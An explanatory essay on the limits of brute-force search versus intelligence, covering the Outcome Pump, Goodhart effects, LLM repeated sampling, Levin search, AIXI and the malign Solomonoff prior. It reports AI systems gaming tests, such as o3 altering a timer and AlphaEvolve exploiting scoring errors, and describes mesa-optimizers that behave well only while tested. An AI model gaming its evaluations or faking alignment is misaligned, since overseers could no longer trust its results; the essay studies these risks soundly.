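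The laptop could probably supply quite a lot of the model by itself. Physicists already know the equations that govern ordinary chemistry to very high accuracy, and chemists use approximations mainly because the exact equations take too long to solve. With the laptop, nobody would need the approximations. More computing could therefore replace laboratory work for a question such as how strongly a molecule binds to a known protein.

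To find a cure for a particular patient's cancer, the owner needs more than equations. Someone has to measure the patient's body to give the simulation its starting state, and the owner has to define recovery in terms of simulated atoms. One reader who was enthusiastic about the laptop concluded that the ultimate goal was a model of physics as complete as the rules of Go, but admitted to not knowing how to get one.

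### What no finite search can test

Some tests are impossible for any computer. The best known is checking whether a given program will eventually halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly for every program.

Suppose a program, H, could correctly determine whether any given program halts. A programmer could then write another program, D, that runs H on D's own code. D is written to loop forever if H's output is "halts" and to stop if the output is "runs forever". Either way H is wrong about D, so H cannot exist, and an unbounded search for it would never end.

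The laptop can show that a program halts by running it fast enough, but as with the busy beaver machines, running a program can never show that it won't halt. A reader of the thought experiment noticed that the laptop's speed setting would run into the same problem if it accepted any program that prints a number, because the laptop would need to recognize programs that never print one.

The busy beaver numbers would supply the missing test. Any five-state machine still running after 47,176,870 steps will run forever. Anyone who knew the corresponding number for a larger size could use it to test whether any machine of that size halts. But the numbers eventually grow faster than any function a program can compute. In 2023 Johannes Riebel described a 745-state machine that halts only if the standard axioms of mathematics contradict each other. If those axioms are consistent, they cannot prove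 the value of the busy beaver number for 745 states.

The limit extends well beyond halting. Henry Rice proved in 1951 that no program can decide, for every program, any question about what it does, unless the answer is the same for all programs. This rules out a general test for "never gives a wrong answer" or "never deletes a file". The laptop could still test whether a program deletes no file in its first googol steps.

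None of this favours intelligence over brute force. As far as anyone knows, people can't decide every case either. An unbounded search through proofs would also have found the arguments that settled the last undecided five-state machines, since each is a finite text that a checker accepts.

### The outcome pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines the Outcome Pump, a device that selects outcomes without thought. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified condition holds. If the condition is that a coin lands heads, the user flips the coin once and sees heads, never experiencing the failed attempts.

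The pump can also favour some outcomes without insisting on them. The user sets a reset probability for each outcome, and the chance of ending up with an outcome is then proportional to

(its ordinary probability) × (1 − its reset probability)

If the reset probability is 99% for heads and 1% for tails, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times out of 100. For a machine that dispenses money, reset probabilities of 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100 multiply the odds of getting $100 rather than $10 by ten. A user can therefore seek as much money as possible without knowing the maximum.

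The pump is a brute-force search that takes no time, but the chance that its time machine breaks down limits which targets it can reach. If that chance is one in a trillion, the pump can reach targets of about 40 bits. For less probable targets, the user is more likely to see a broken pump than the desired outcome.

In Yudkowsky's story, the user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump can't interpret English, but it has scanners and can match patterns. The user holds up a photograph of her and sets the reset probability to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, a long way from the centre of the building.

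The pump also has a regret button, and it is set to avoid almost any future in which a user presses it. This does not guarantee that users will be satisfied, though it seems to, because a future in which the user cannot press the button passes just as well as one in which the user has no reason to. In this case, a burning beam falls and kills the user as he reaches for the button.

If the user adds a condition that the building must not explode, the mother might instead fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Each patch excludes one bad outcome and leaves the rest. The user wants her alive, unhurt and not terrified, and would let the family dog die to save her, but not a neighbour. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality," because he argues that a list of patches would grow into a giant lookup table of judgments about every possible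 future.

A human rescuer doesn't need such a list. Most people would never think of blowing up the building, so the request sounds safe to anyone who imagines a person carrying it out. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky stressed that the essay is about how much information it takes to specify human values, not whether an intelligent machine could understand them. Placing a perfect description of the user's wishes next to the pump would not make it safer, because the pump responds only to the condition.

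But the conclusion is too strong for modest wishes. One reader objected that the pump only reruns the world until the condition is met, so it isn't malicious. It favours whatever was already most likely to satisfy the condition. Suppose the mother must be 30 metres from the building within ten minutes. If a rescue has a chance of one in 100, and an explosion that throws her that far has a chance of one in 10,000, the pump produces a rescue 99% of the time. If she must be 100 metres away within ten seconds, no rescuer could manage it, and an explosion or something stranger becomes almost certain.

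Leaving something out of the condition therefore does the most damage when the intended route to success is very unlikely, and those are the cases in which anyone would need a pump.

### What such a device could compute

Computer scientists have studied similar devices under the name *postselection*, which means running a computation with a random outcome and counting only the runs that meet some condition. An ordinary computer with a pump could solve the satisfiability problem in one short run. The computer picks values for the *n* variables at random and checks the formula, and time resets if the check fails.

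The pump would break down if the formula had no solution. To prevent this, the program has a tiny chance, say 2^−2n, of answering "no solution" and passing. When a solution exists, a random guess finds one with probability at least 2^−n, so a correct answer is at least 2^n times as likely as a false "no solution". When none exists, "no solution" is the only answer that can pass.

A quantum computer with a pump could do more. In *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time* (2005), Scott Aaronson proved that such a machine could efficiently solve exactly the problems in a class called PP. A typical problem is to decide whether more than half of the possible assignments satisfy a formula. The answer may depend on a single assignment out of 2^n, so finding one solution isn't enough. The quantum computer can turn the count into an amplitude, and postselection can magnify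 even a tiny difference until a measurement detects it.

A computer that could send data back in time might be more powerful still. Aaronson and John Watrous showed in *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent* (2008) that it could efficiently solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those that need only a modest amount of memory, however long they take. An ordinary brute-force search uses little memory, so PSPACE includes every search whose test also uses little memory.

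Their result uses the physicist David Deutsch's model of time travel, in which whatever goes round the loop must come out with the same probabilities as it went in. The computer performs one step of a long calculation on the data each time round. When the calculation finishes, the computer records the answer next to the data and starts again. A wrong answer can't last, because the end of the calculation would replace it. In the only consistent history, every stage of the calculation is equally likely and already has the right answer attached. The user reads the answer after a single trip.

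Yudkowsky's pump is closer to another model, which Seth Lloyd and colleagues published in 2011. In that model, contradictory histories don't happen, and the power of a quantum computer falls back to PP. Aaronson, Mohammad Bavarian and Giulio Gueltrini showed in 2016 that a computer in Deutsch's model could solve even the halting problem if the loop can hold unlimited data.

Nobody expects to build these devices, but the theorems are useful because they show that selection can achieve a great deal when trials use no resources. Each theorem starts with a problem that already includes a test for solutions.

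### How more search finds more errors

Most real tests make mistakes. The serious kind for a search is a *false positive*, a candidate that passes but isn't in the target. Let *p* be the chance that a random candidate is right and passes, and *f* the chance that it is wrong and passes. A search that stops at the first candidate to pass will be right with probability

p / (p + f)

A longer search finds more candidates that pass the test, but it doesn't raise the proportion of them that are right. Suppose a test passes every right candidate and one wrong candidate in 10,000. If one candidate in 100 is right, about 99% of those that pass are right, but if only one in a million is right, about 99% of those that pass are wrong.

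A search can therefore hit a target of *b* bits reliably only if its test passes fewer than one wrong candidate in 2^b. A narrower target needs a better test as well as more trials. The same formula applies to the burning building, with the rescue as *p* and the explosion as *f*.

Errors do even more harm when the test gives a score and the search keeps the highest. This is called *best-of-n* selection: draw *n* candidates and keep the one with the best score. A standard measure of how hard it selects is the divergence between the winners and ordinary candidates, which is

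log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from ranking candidates between 0 and 1. An ordinary candidate is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, while the best of *n* has a probability density of n·u^(n−1) at rank *u*. The formula is the average of the natural logarithm of that density over the winners. Dividing by 0.693 converts the result to bits, which gives 8.5 bits for a thousand candidates.

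The earlier rule of log2 *R* bits for *R* trials would give ten. The two figures differ because the best of a thousand misses the top thousandth about 37% of the time. The formula assumes that no two candidates tie. In 2024 Ahmad Beirami and colleagues proved that with ties it gives only an upper limit.

To see what an error does, suppose that true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the test measures it perfectly, except that one candidate in 10,000 is a dud. Duds are worthless, but the test gives them a higher score than anything else. The search picks a dud whenever there is one among its *n* candidates:

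| Candidates (n) | Divergence in bits | Chance of picking a dud | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.1% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 1% | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 8.5 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 11.8 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 15.2 | 99.995% | 0.00005 |

The best number of candidates here is about 100, the square root of 10,000. An unlimited search is certain to produce a worthless result, although the measured score keeps improving.

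This is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target. Some errors do less damage. If the score is true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width, then on average half of any increase in score reflects higher quality. The top candidate's score overstates its quality, but searching more candidates still finds better ones on average.

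The effect of selection depends on how often very large errors occur. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that when extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, selecting for ever higher scores eventually returns average quality to its level without selection.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. Then they picked the answer that a smaller model scored highest out of up to 60,000, and scored it with the large model. As the number of answers grew, the large model's score rose at first and then tended to level off or fall, while the smaller model's kept rising. Bigger imitators, which made fewer mistakes, could choose from more answers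 before this happened.

### Repeated sampling from language models

Researchers can use language models to study brute-force search with real tests of different quality, because a model can answer the same question thousands of times. The attempts are far better than random text, but the model makes each one without using the others.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues asked a DeepSeek coding model to fix 300 real faults in open-source software, using the projects' own tests to recognize a successful fix. The model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt per fault and 56% with 250. The best system of the time fixed 43% with one attempt per fault.

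They also gave a small Llama model competition mathematics problems. At least one answer was right on 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts, and on 98.4% with 10,000. But someone who doesn't know the right answer has to choose between the attempts. Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer and using models trained to score answers. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts, the best improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly.

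Choosing the model's most common answer works well when the model is usually right, but it fails when the right answer turns up once in a thousand attempts, the case where making that many attempts would be useful.

Software tests are much better, but they have errors too. In *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024), Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined two sets of short programming problems. They let models keep trying until a program passed the standard tests, then checked it with a much larger set of tests. Weaker models were more likely to produce programs that passed the standard tests but failed the larger set. On those problems, no number of attempts would let a weak enough model match a strong one's first attempt. If a wrong program did more harm than no program, the best number of attempts could be below ten.

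This follows from the ratio p / (p + f), because a weaker model produces fewer correct programs for each plausible wrong one. The larger benchmark that Brown and colleagues used has the same problem. In 2025, the UTBoost project wrote extra tests for that benchmark and its sister benchmarks, and found 345 faulty fixes that had passed the original tests.

Results from 2025 were more encouraging about imperfect tests. Eric Zhao, Pranjal Awasthi and Sreenivas Gollapudi had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write up to 200 answers to each problem and then check them repeatedly. With this method, it outscored OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length, on several benchmarks. The checks became more accurate as the number of answers grew, partly because comparing two conflicting answers helps locate a mistake. So more search doesn't have to make a test less reliable if the searcher uses the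 extra candidates to improve it.

Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined many weak judges in a system called Weaver, giving more weight to those that seemed more reliable. Weaver chose among answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and its choices were right 87.7% of the time on average, about the same as OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini at 86.7%.

If two tests make independent errors and each passes one wrong candidate in 10,000, only one wrong candidate in 100 million will pass both. Adding the second test therefore lets a search handle a target about 13 bits narrower. The independent Lean checkers offer the same kind of protection. Language models tend to make similar mistakes, so adding another model as a judge usually helps much less.

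A search that chooses candidates more cleverly can still exploit flaws in the test. In 2025 Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner applied AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs step by step, to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited rounding errors or loose definitions in the scoring code instead of solving the problem, so the researchers had to make the scoring stricter. The same year the evaluation organization METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks. In one run, the model altered the timer that measured its program's speed.

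A guided search can find a test's errors in far fewer trials than a blind search. An intelligent agent avoids them only if it knows the test's purpose and prefers achieving that purpose to getting a high score.

### When checking is easier than finding

The usual reply is that this matters less than it seems, because checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. A Bitcoin miner needs around 10^23 attempts to find a block, but anyone can check the block with a single attempt. Mowshowitz reports that Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind the Riemann proof runs from 6 October to 16 November. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds.

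Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind that proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". If he is right, the supply of good tests will increasingly determine what any search, blind or guided, can achieve.

The reply is strongest for problems in the class NP, where by definition a right answer comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly. It is weaker for claims that something doesn't exist. In the Pythagorean triples problem, the formally verified check of the proof that no valid division exists took nearly twice as much processor time as the original computation.

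A claim that White can force a win from some position is also hard to check, because one has to consider every reply. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a weak computer can check any claim of this kind, for problems in PSPACE, by sending random queries to an all-powerful computer, and will almost certainly detect a false claim. The laptop could serve as the all-powerful computer, but the claim still has to be an exact mathematical one.

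Many things people want, such as a good play, are easy to recognize but have no exact definition. Someone who reads five plays a day for 50 years gets through about 91,000, so all of humanity could judge enough plays to search for a target of about 49 bits. At 4.75 bits per character, that many random trials would be enough to produce a specified string of about ten characters.

The laptop could replace these readers with a simulated one if it had an accurate enough model of a person. But it would then test every text of the right length, including any that happened to win approval by confusing the simulated reader, and a search for the strongest approval would favour those. The real playwright avoids this problem because he never came across those texts.

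## When the candidates are programs

A search can try computer programs instead of answers. It runs each program and tests the output, continuing until one passes. The list of all programs contains every method anyone has written or will write, so nobody has to think of the right one. This is the strongest case for replacing intelligence with brute force, because one fixed procedure with no subject knowledge is as fast as the best program for the problem, apart from a constant factor.

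### Levin's universal search

The mathematician Leonid Levin published the procedure in 1973. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) introduces it with two programs. Someone who has two programs for a problem and doesn't know which is faster can run both at half speed and stop when either finishes. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster program alone.

Levin's search gives a program of *l* bits a fraction 2^−l of the computing time, so each extra bit halves its share. These fractions add up to at most one, as long as no program is the beginning of another. Equal shares wouldn't work because there are infinitely many programs.

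A simple version works in phases:

1. In phase *i*, run every program of up to *i* bits from the start, and give a program of *l* bits 2^(i−l) steps. In phase 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one.
2. Test anything a program outputs, and count the test towards its steps.
3. Stop if an output passes. Otherwise go on to the next phase, which doubles every budget.

A program that runs forever can't hold up the others, since its budget runs out in every phase.

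Suppose a program of *l* bits can produce a right answer and have it tested in *t* steps. It will succeed in the first phase where 2^(i−l) is at least *t*. In that phase, 2^i is at least 2^l × t but less than twice as much. The phase takes at most 2^i steps, and all the earlier phases together take fewer than that, so the whole search takes less than 4 × 2^l × t steps. A version that keeps every program running, instead of restarting it, avoids the factor of four:

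time ≤ 2^l × t

The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, so the tightest bound comes from the program with the smallest 2^l × t. The search is also never much worse than trying the answers directly, because a program only slightly longer than an answer can print it.

Searching through programs can be far better than searching through outputs directly when a short program has a long output. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle involves moving a stack of *n* disks between three pegs, and the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. For 30 disks that is over a billion moves, which nobody could find by trying sequences of moves. But a few lines of code solve the puzzle for any number of disks, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built a variant of Levin's search that found such a program. He helped the search by training it on a simpler task first and letting it reuse the code.

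Levin's search needs a fast test, since it may have to check an enormous number of wrong outputs. If the problem has no solution, the search runs forever.

### A constant nobody could afford

Suppose the best solver for some problem is 1,000 characters long, or 8,000 bits, and takes n^3 steps when the answer has n bits. Levin's search then takes up to 2^8000 × n^3 steps, where 2^8000 is about 10^2,408.

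| Bits in the answer | The solver alone | Levin's search, by way of the solver | Trying every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2^20 steps | 2^8,020 | 2^100 |
| 8,040 | 2^39 | 2^8,039 | 2^8,040 |
| 1,000,000 | 2^60 | 2^8,060 | 2^1,000,000 |

For a 100-bit answer, the search would find a program that just prints the answer long before it found the solver. Above about 8,040 bits, finding the solver takes less computation than trying every answer, and this advantage grows without limit as the answers get longer. The factor of 2^8000 stays the same however large the problem gets, so theorists can ignore it when they compare growth rates or assume an unbounded search.

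A physically bounded brute-force search can't replace intelligence when the candidates are programs. Lloyd estimates that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang. If running and testing the right program takes a million steps, a search using all of those operations could find it only if it were no longer than about 379 bits, which is about 47 characters, or roughly half a line.

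*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes an algorithm that avoids the large factor by which Levin search multiplies running time. The algorithm starts from an exact specification of the problem. It spends a tenth of its time searching through all possible proofs for ones showing that a program meets the specification within some time limit. It spends another tenth calculating those limits for the given input, and the remaining 80% running whichever program has the lowest limit so far. The total time is at most about five times the running time of the fastest program with such a proof, plus some overhead. The output doesn't need testing because the proof already guarantees that it is correct.

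Hutter's example was multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about 2n^3 operations by the usual method and about n^2.81 by a cleverer one. If a faster method exists and has a formal proof of its speed, Hutter's algorithm matches it to within a factor of about five on large enough matrices, even if nobody has discovered it. But the algorithm's overhead includes a term that doubles with each extra bit of proof length. A proof of 10,000 bits would delay the first useful result by more than 2^10,000 steps.

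Experience can also reduce the constant. Someone who has already solved similar problems can build a new solver from familiar parts and describe it in fewer bits. Each bit saved halves the search, so shortening the description of an 8,000-bit solver by 100 bits makes the search 2^100 times faster. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) prove a general version of this, in which the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information that past data carries about the solution. They conclude that a system with a perfect test and no time limit doesn't need to learn anything, and that intelligence in that setting only saves time.

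This result supports the claim that search can replace intelligence about as strongly as a theorem could, but it assumes that a test for success is already available. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that most real problems also involve learning what counts as success.

### The shortest program

The length of a program is also a way to measure how much pattern there is in its output. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

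K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }

Here *U* is a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program, and *l(p)* is the length of program *p* in bits. Switching to a different universal computer changes *K* by at most the length of a program that translates between them.

Ten million identical digits have a complexity of perhaps a hundred bits, which is why they seemed easier to produce than a song. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2^(*n*−10) programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one *n*-bit string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

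No program can calculate K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose K is above a million bits. That short program would describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. A search can find shorter and shorter programs for a string, but it can't always show that it has found the shortest, because some of the remaining candidates may never halt.

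### Solomonoff's predictor

In many problems, a searcher has only observations and no test for the right answer. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction uses all programs to predict what comes next. It gives each program a weight of 2^−l, where l is the program's length in bits, discards any program whose output disagrees with the observations, and adds up the remaining weights behind each prediction. If only two programs remain, a 10-bit one that predicts a 1 and a 13-bit one that predicts a 0, the odds are eight to one in favour of 1. The initial weights make up the *Solomonoff prior*, also called the universal prior.

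Suppose a program of *l* bits generates the observations, and the predictor always chooses whichever next bit has more weight. The total weight starts at one or less. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, because the programs that predicted the wrong bit drop out. The true program never drops out, so the total can't fall below its weight, 2^−l. The predictor therefore makes at most *l* mistakes, however long it runs. If the source is random but follows a computable probability rule, the predicted probabilities converge to the true ones.

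The predictor is uncomputable, and its early predictions depend on the choice of universal computer. Defenders usually reply that the predictions from different choices eventually converge and that computable approximations exist. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these replies conflict, because the computable approximations don't always converge.

### AIXI

Hutter extended Solomonoff's theory from predicting to acting. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) begins by noting that unlimited computing would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has defined those problems exactly. Hutter proposed AIXI as a definition that covers them all.

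At each step, the agent, AIXI, acts and its environment returns an observation and a reward. To choose an action, AIXI considers every program that could be the environment, discards those that contradict its history, and gives each of the rest a weight of 2^−l, where l is the program's length in bits. It uses these weights to calculate the average reward of every possible plan up to some horizon, including how each plan would respond to later observations. It takes the first action of the best plan, then repeats the process after seeing the result.

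By construction, no agent has a higher average reward than AIXI under these weights. Hutter also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in one. He expected a stronger claim to be true, that no agent could learn to solve problems much faster, but the paper does not prove it. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that Pareto optimality means very little here, because every agent has it when the class includes all computable environments. They also found that a bad choice of universal computer can make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy, because it calculates that departing from the policy risks a permanent loss of reward.

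One of Hutter's examples shows why no agent can do well everywhere. The first action leads either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0, and nothing shows in advance which action leads where. Whichever action an agent chooses, there is an environment in which it leads to hell. In a second example, only one of *N* actions ever earns a reward, and even AIXI may fail *N* − 1 times before finding it. A robot faces a similar problem if its battery runs flat before it has learned about charging. Unlimited computing lets an agent draw every conclusion from the observations it has, but doesn't give it new ones.

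AIXI is uncomputable because it uses Solomonoff's sum over all programs. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per turn. Before its first turn, it goes through every proof up to a certain length and keeps the programs proven never to overestimate their future reward. On each turn, every remaining program outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. This takes about t × 2^l steps per turn.

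The theorem for AIXItl says that its estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within those limits that comes with a short enough proof. The theorem doesn't guarantee that AIXItl will do as well as a program that acts well but has no provable good estimate of its own prospects. Hutter also notes that a program may start a plan that the program chosen on the next turn can't continue, much as it is hard to take over someone else's chess game halfway through. The search for proofs also takes far longer than the turns themselves.

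### An agent outside its world

In AIXI, Hutter's model, the agent and the environment are two machines that share only a channel for actions and a channel for observations, so neither can read or change the other's working memory. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare this to a person playing a video game, who can lose the game but can't be overwritten by it. A real computer is part of the world it acts on and can be destroyed, for example by a falling anvil, but AIXI can't represent a world in which its own reasoning stops.

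Other agents cause a related problem. AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI therefore does not consider any world that contains a second AIXI.

The obvious repair is to have the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter proved that even in a very simple environment, which repeats each action back to the agent, the repaired agent never reliably learns the pattern for some sequences of actions. Those sequences are chosen to be difficult, and the agent might never produce one. Rescaling the probabilities so that they always add up to one lets the agent learn any deterministic environment.

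Wyeth and Hutter prefer an approach that gives both the agent and its environments access to a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about machines that use the same device. This lets agents reason about others as powerful as themselves. That version still assumes unlimited computing, but it suggests the separation is a removable feature of the original model rather than a permanent obstacle to program search.

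### Searches that find planners

A program search may succeed by finding an intelligent program. If the shortest program that solves a range of hard problems works by forming plans and pursuing goals, the search has produced intelligence without needing any to begin with.

Chess shows why short programs may plan moves instead of looking them up. A lookup table needs an entry for each of about 10^43 positions, but in the early 1980s David Horne fitted a chess program into 672 bytes of memory, leaving out castling and a few other rules. That is 5,376 bits, so a search that tries shorter programs first would reach it long before the table.

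A search over programs may still find a crude planner. Levin's search effectively ranks each program by its length plus the logarithm of its running time. For Shannon's full search of 10^120 lines, running time adds 399 bits, while for a program that needed only a billion steps it would add 30. If both play perfectly, the faster program comes first only if it is less than 369 bits, or 46 characters, longer. Playing perfect chess that quickly probably takes more knowledge than would fit in 46 characters, so Levin's search would reach another brute-force search first. A strict limit on running time would rule that program out, and the search could then return only a program with shortcuts.

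*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, examines what happens when a search produces a program that is itself an optimizer. They call such a program a *mesa-optimizer*. It searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective it contains. The outer search selects programs only by their behaviour on the test, so a program whose objective differs from the intended one passes just as easily if it behaves well in every tested case. In their most worrying case, the program detects that it is being tested, behaves well in order to be selected, and pursues its own objective afterwards.

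There is now evidence that training can produce planning. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a neural network that had been trained to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, but not programmed to plan. They found that the network internally represented where it would push boxes several moves later, and that changing this representation changed what it did.

Evidence of planning isn't evidence of hidden goals. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2024 that you can't infer deception in neural networks by counting the possible goals that would lead to good behaviour in training, because training doesn't pick at random from everything that passes. This objection is reasonable for neural networks but weaker for a literal enumeration of programs, where the weight of each kind of program determines which kind the search is likely to find first. But many problems don't require goals. The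 shortest program that factors large numbers probably contains nothing like a goal, whereas goals would be much more useful in a program that must act well for years in an unfamiliar world.

### Agents inside the Solomonoff prior

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that even a perfect predictor could fall under the influence of agents. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument at length. It has four steps:

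1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes, because simple laws can produce complicated results. In some of those universes, intelligent beings evolve.
2. Some of these beings work out that people in other universes make decisions with the help of the Solomonoff prior.
3. They take control of the part of their universe that the program reads out as its output. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules, this might be one cell sampled at regular intervals.
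4. They output accurate predictions of what the people see until an important decision, and then a false one that serves their own ends.

This matters only if such programs carry a lot of weight. The honest program has to specify the laws of our universe and then locate the predictor's data in it, which could take many bits. The beings can work out which data someone is likely to care about, so their program doesn't have to specify it. If that makes their program 100 bits shorter overall, it starts with 2^100 times the weight.

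Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, thinks the danger extends well beyond Solomonoff's theory, to any agent that prefers simple explanations, is intelligent enough to reason about other universes, and uses hypotheses that describe its own observations rather than the world. Kosoy's example is a being that wizards summon to save their world. The being wonders why it is the summoned one rather than a milkmaid, and concludes that someone is probably simulating its particular viewpoint. It then tries to please the simulators instead of the wizards. David Matolcsi agrees in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the argument hardly depends on the Solomonoff prior.

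Another reviewer replied that the predictor's guarantees leave these beings little influence. Each false prediction lowers their weight, so given enough data they can't keep any influence that requires predicting worse than the true hypothesis. But the guarantee limits the number of mistakes, not the damage each one does, so a single well-timed false prediction might be enough. The guarantee also fails when the predictions affect the world, as AIXI's do.

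A third objection, raised by the blogger nostalgebraist in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), is that the prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a program can't calculate it to find out where anyone is using it. A commenter replied that they don't need to, since a method that uses little computation can often predict what one that uses more will do. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is possible in this case.

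Wyeth used to think that if the prior gives a high probability to our being in a simulation, perhaps we should believe it too, and there is no attack to worry about. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, from April 2025, explains why he now takes the argument more seriously. The dispute matters little for an ordinary search with an exact test, such as one for a factor of a large number, because a wrong answer fails the test no matter what produced it.

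### Repeating evolution

Evolution is the only process known to have produced minds without a mind to design them. Selection makes it a guided search, though, so it doesn't show that enumeration alone could find a mind. A human genome holds about six billion bits, and trying genomes in order would be hopeless even if an enormous number of them would produce a mind. But a program that simulates evolution could be short, and every such program is on Levin's list.

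In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to repeat evolution. They counted only nervous systems, assuming a simulation could skip most of the chemistry of bodies. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time, and together with other animals they have roughly 10^25 neurons. Simulating a billion years of these nervous systems in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending mainly on how much detail each neuron requires, or between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 operations in all.

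In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated about 10^41 operations. She assumed that most of our ancestors had nervous systems about as powerful as a tiny worm's. At a trillionth of a joule per operation, roughly what current AI chips use, that many operations would use as much energy as the world now consumes in about 170 million years, or as the Sun puts out in four and a half minutes. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could perform even the highest number of operations Shulman and Bostrom estimated in about six seconds.

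These figures leave out the animals' environment. A simulated animal needs food, predators and weather realistic enough for a better brain to be an advantage, and nobody knows how much of this a simulation could simplify. On the other hand, engineers could select for intelligence directly, while natural selection often favoured other traits.

A more basic reason for caution is that everyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did, however rare such planets are. If it evolves on only one in 10^30 planets with simple life, a simulation would need about 10^30 attempts. That would raise the total to between 3 × 10^68 and 3 × 10^81 operations, more than the Sun's remaining energy could power on a computer that erases a bit at each step.

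How much this *observer-selection effect* matters depends on how I should reason from my own existence, which is disputed. Under the self-indication assumption, I should think of myself as a random pick from all the observers who might have existed. My existence is then evidence that observers are common, and the problem largely disappears. Under the self-sampling assumption, I am a random pick only from those who actually exist, so my existence shows little about how often planets like ours produce observers.

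Shulman and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that the effect doesn't distort. Octopuses and crows evolved their cleverness independently of us, and we would be here to ask the question even if they hadn't. This suggests that evolving a clever animal from a simple one doesn't take extraordinary luck, but it doesn't show how much luck it took to evolve the simple animal, since we and octopuses both descend from it.

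If intelligence depended on several very unlikely steps, the rare planets where it evolved would tend to reach it late in their habitable lives. Earth has perhaps a billion habitable years left out of five or six, which is consistent with a handful of such steps. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), Daniel Mills and colleagues argued that there may have been none, and that complex life could not appear until conditions were right, such as there being enough oxygen, but then appeared fairly promptly.

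Hutter raises a different possibility in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which is that evolution may have stored so much information in our genes that a short program starting from nothing might take far too long to gather it again. That would limit only a bounded search.

### Programs that might suffer

A search that runs every program will also run any that contain conscious beings. A reader of the unlimited-laptop story asked whether anyone could rule out that 100 megabytes of code could simulate a suffering human brain. A roundworm's genome would fit in about 25 megabytes, and a program that simulates a whole universe from simple laws could be much shorter.

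For a bounded search the risk is small. Levin's search would give a program of *l* bits a 1/2^l share of Lloyd's 10^120 steps. The program would have to describe a suitable world in about 271 bits, or 34 characters, to get even the lowest estimate of the steps needed to repeat evolution. An unbounded search has no such limit, and the harder the problem, the more steps every short program gets. A search that took 2^8000 steps would give 2^7000 of them to a 1,000-bit program that simulates a universe. The search might simulate immense numbers of creatures before it reached the program its owner wanted, and the phased version would restart their lives in every phase.

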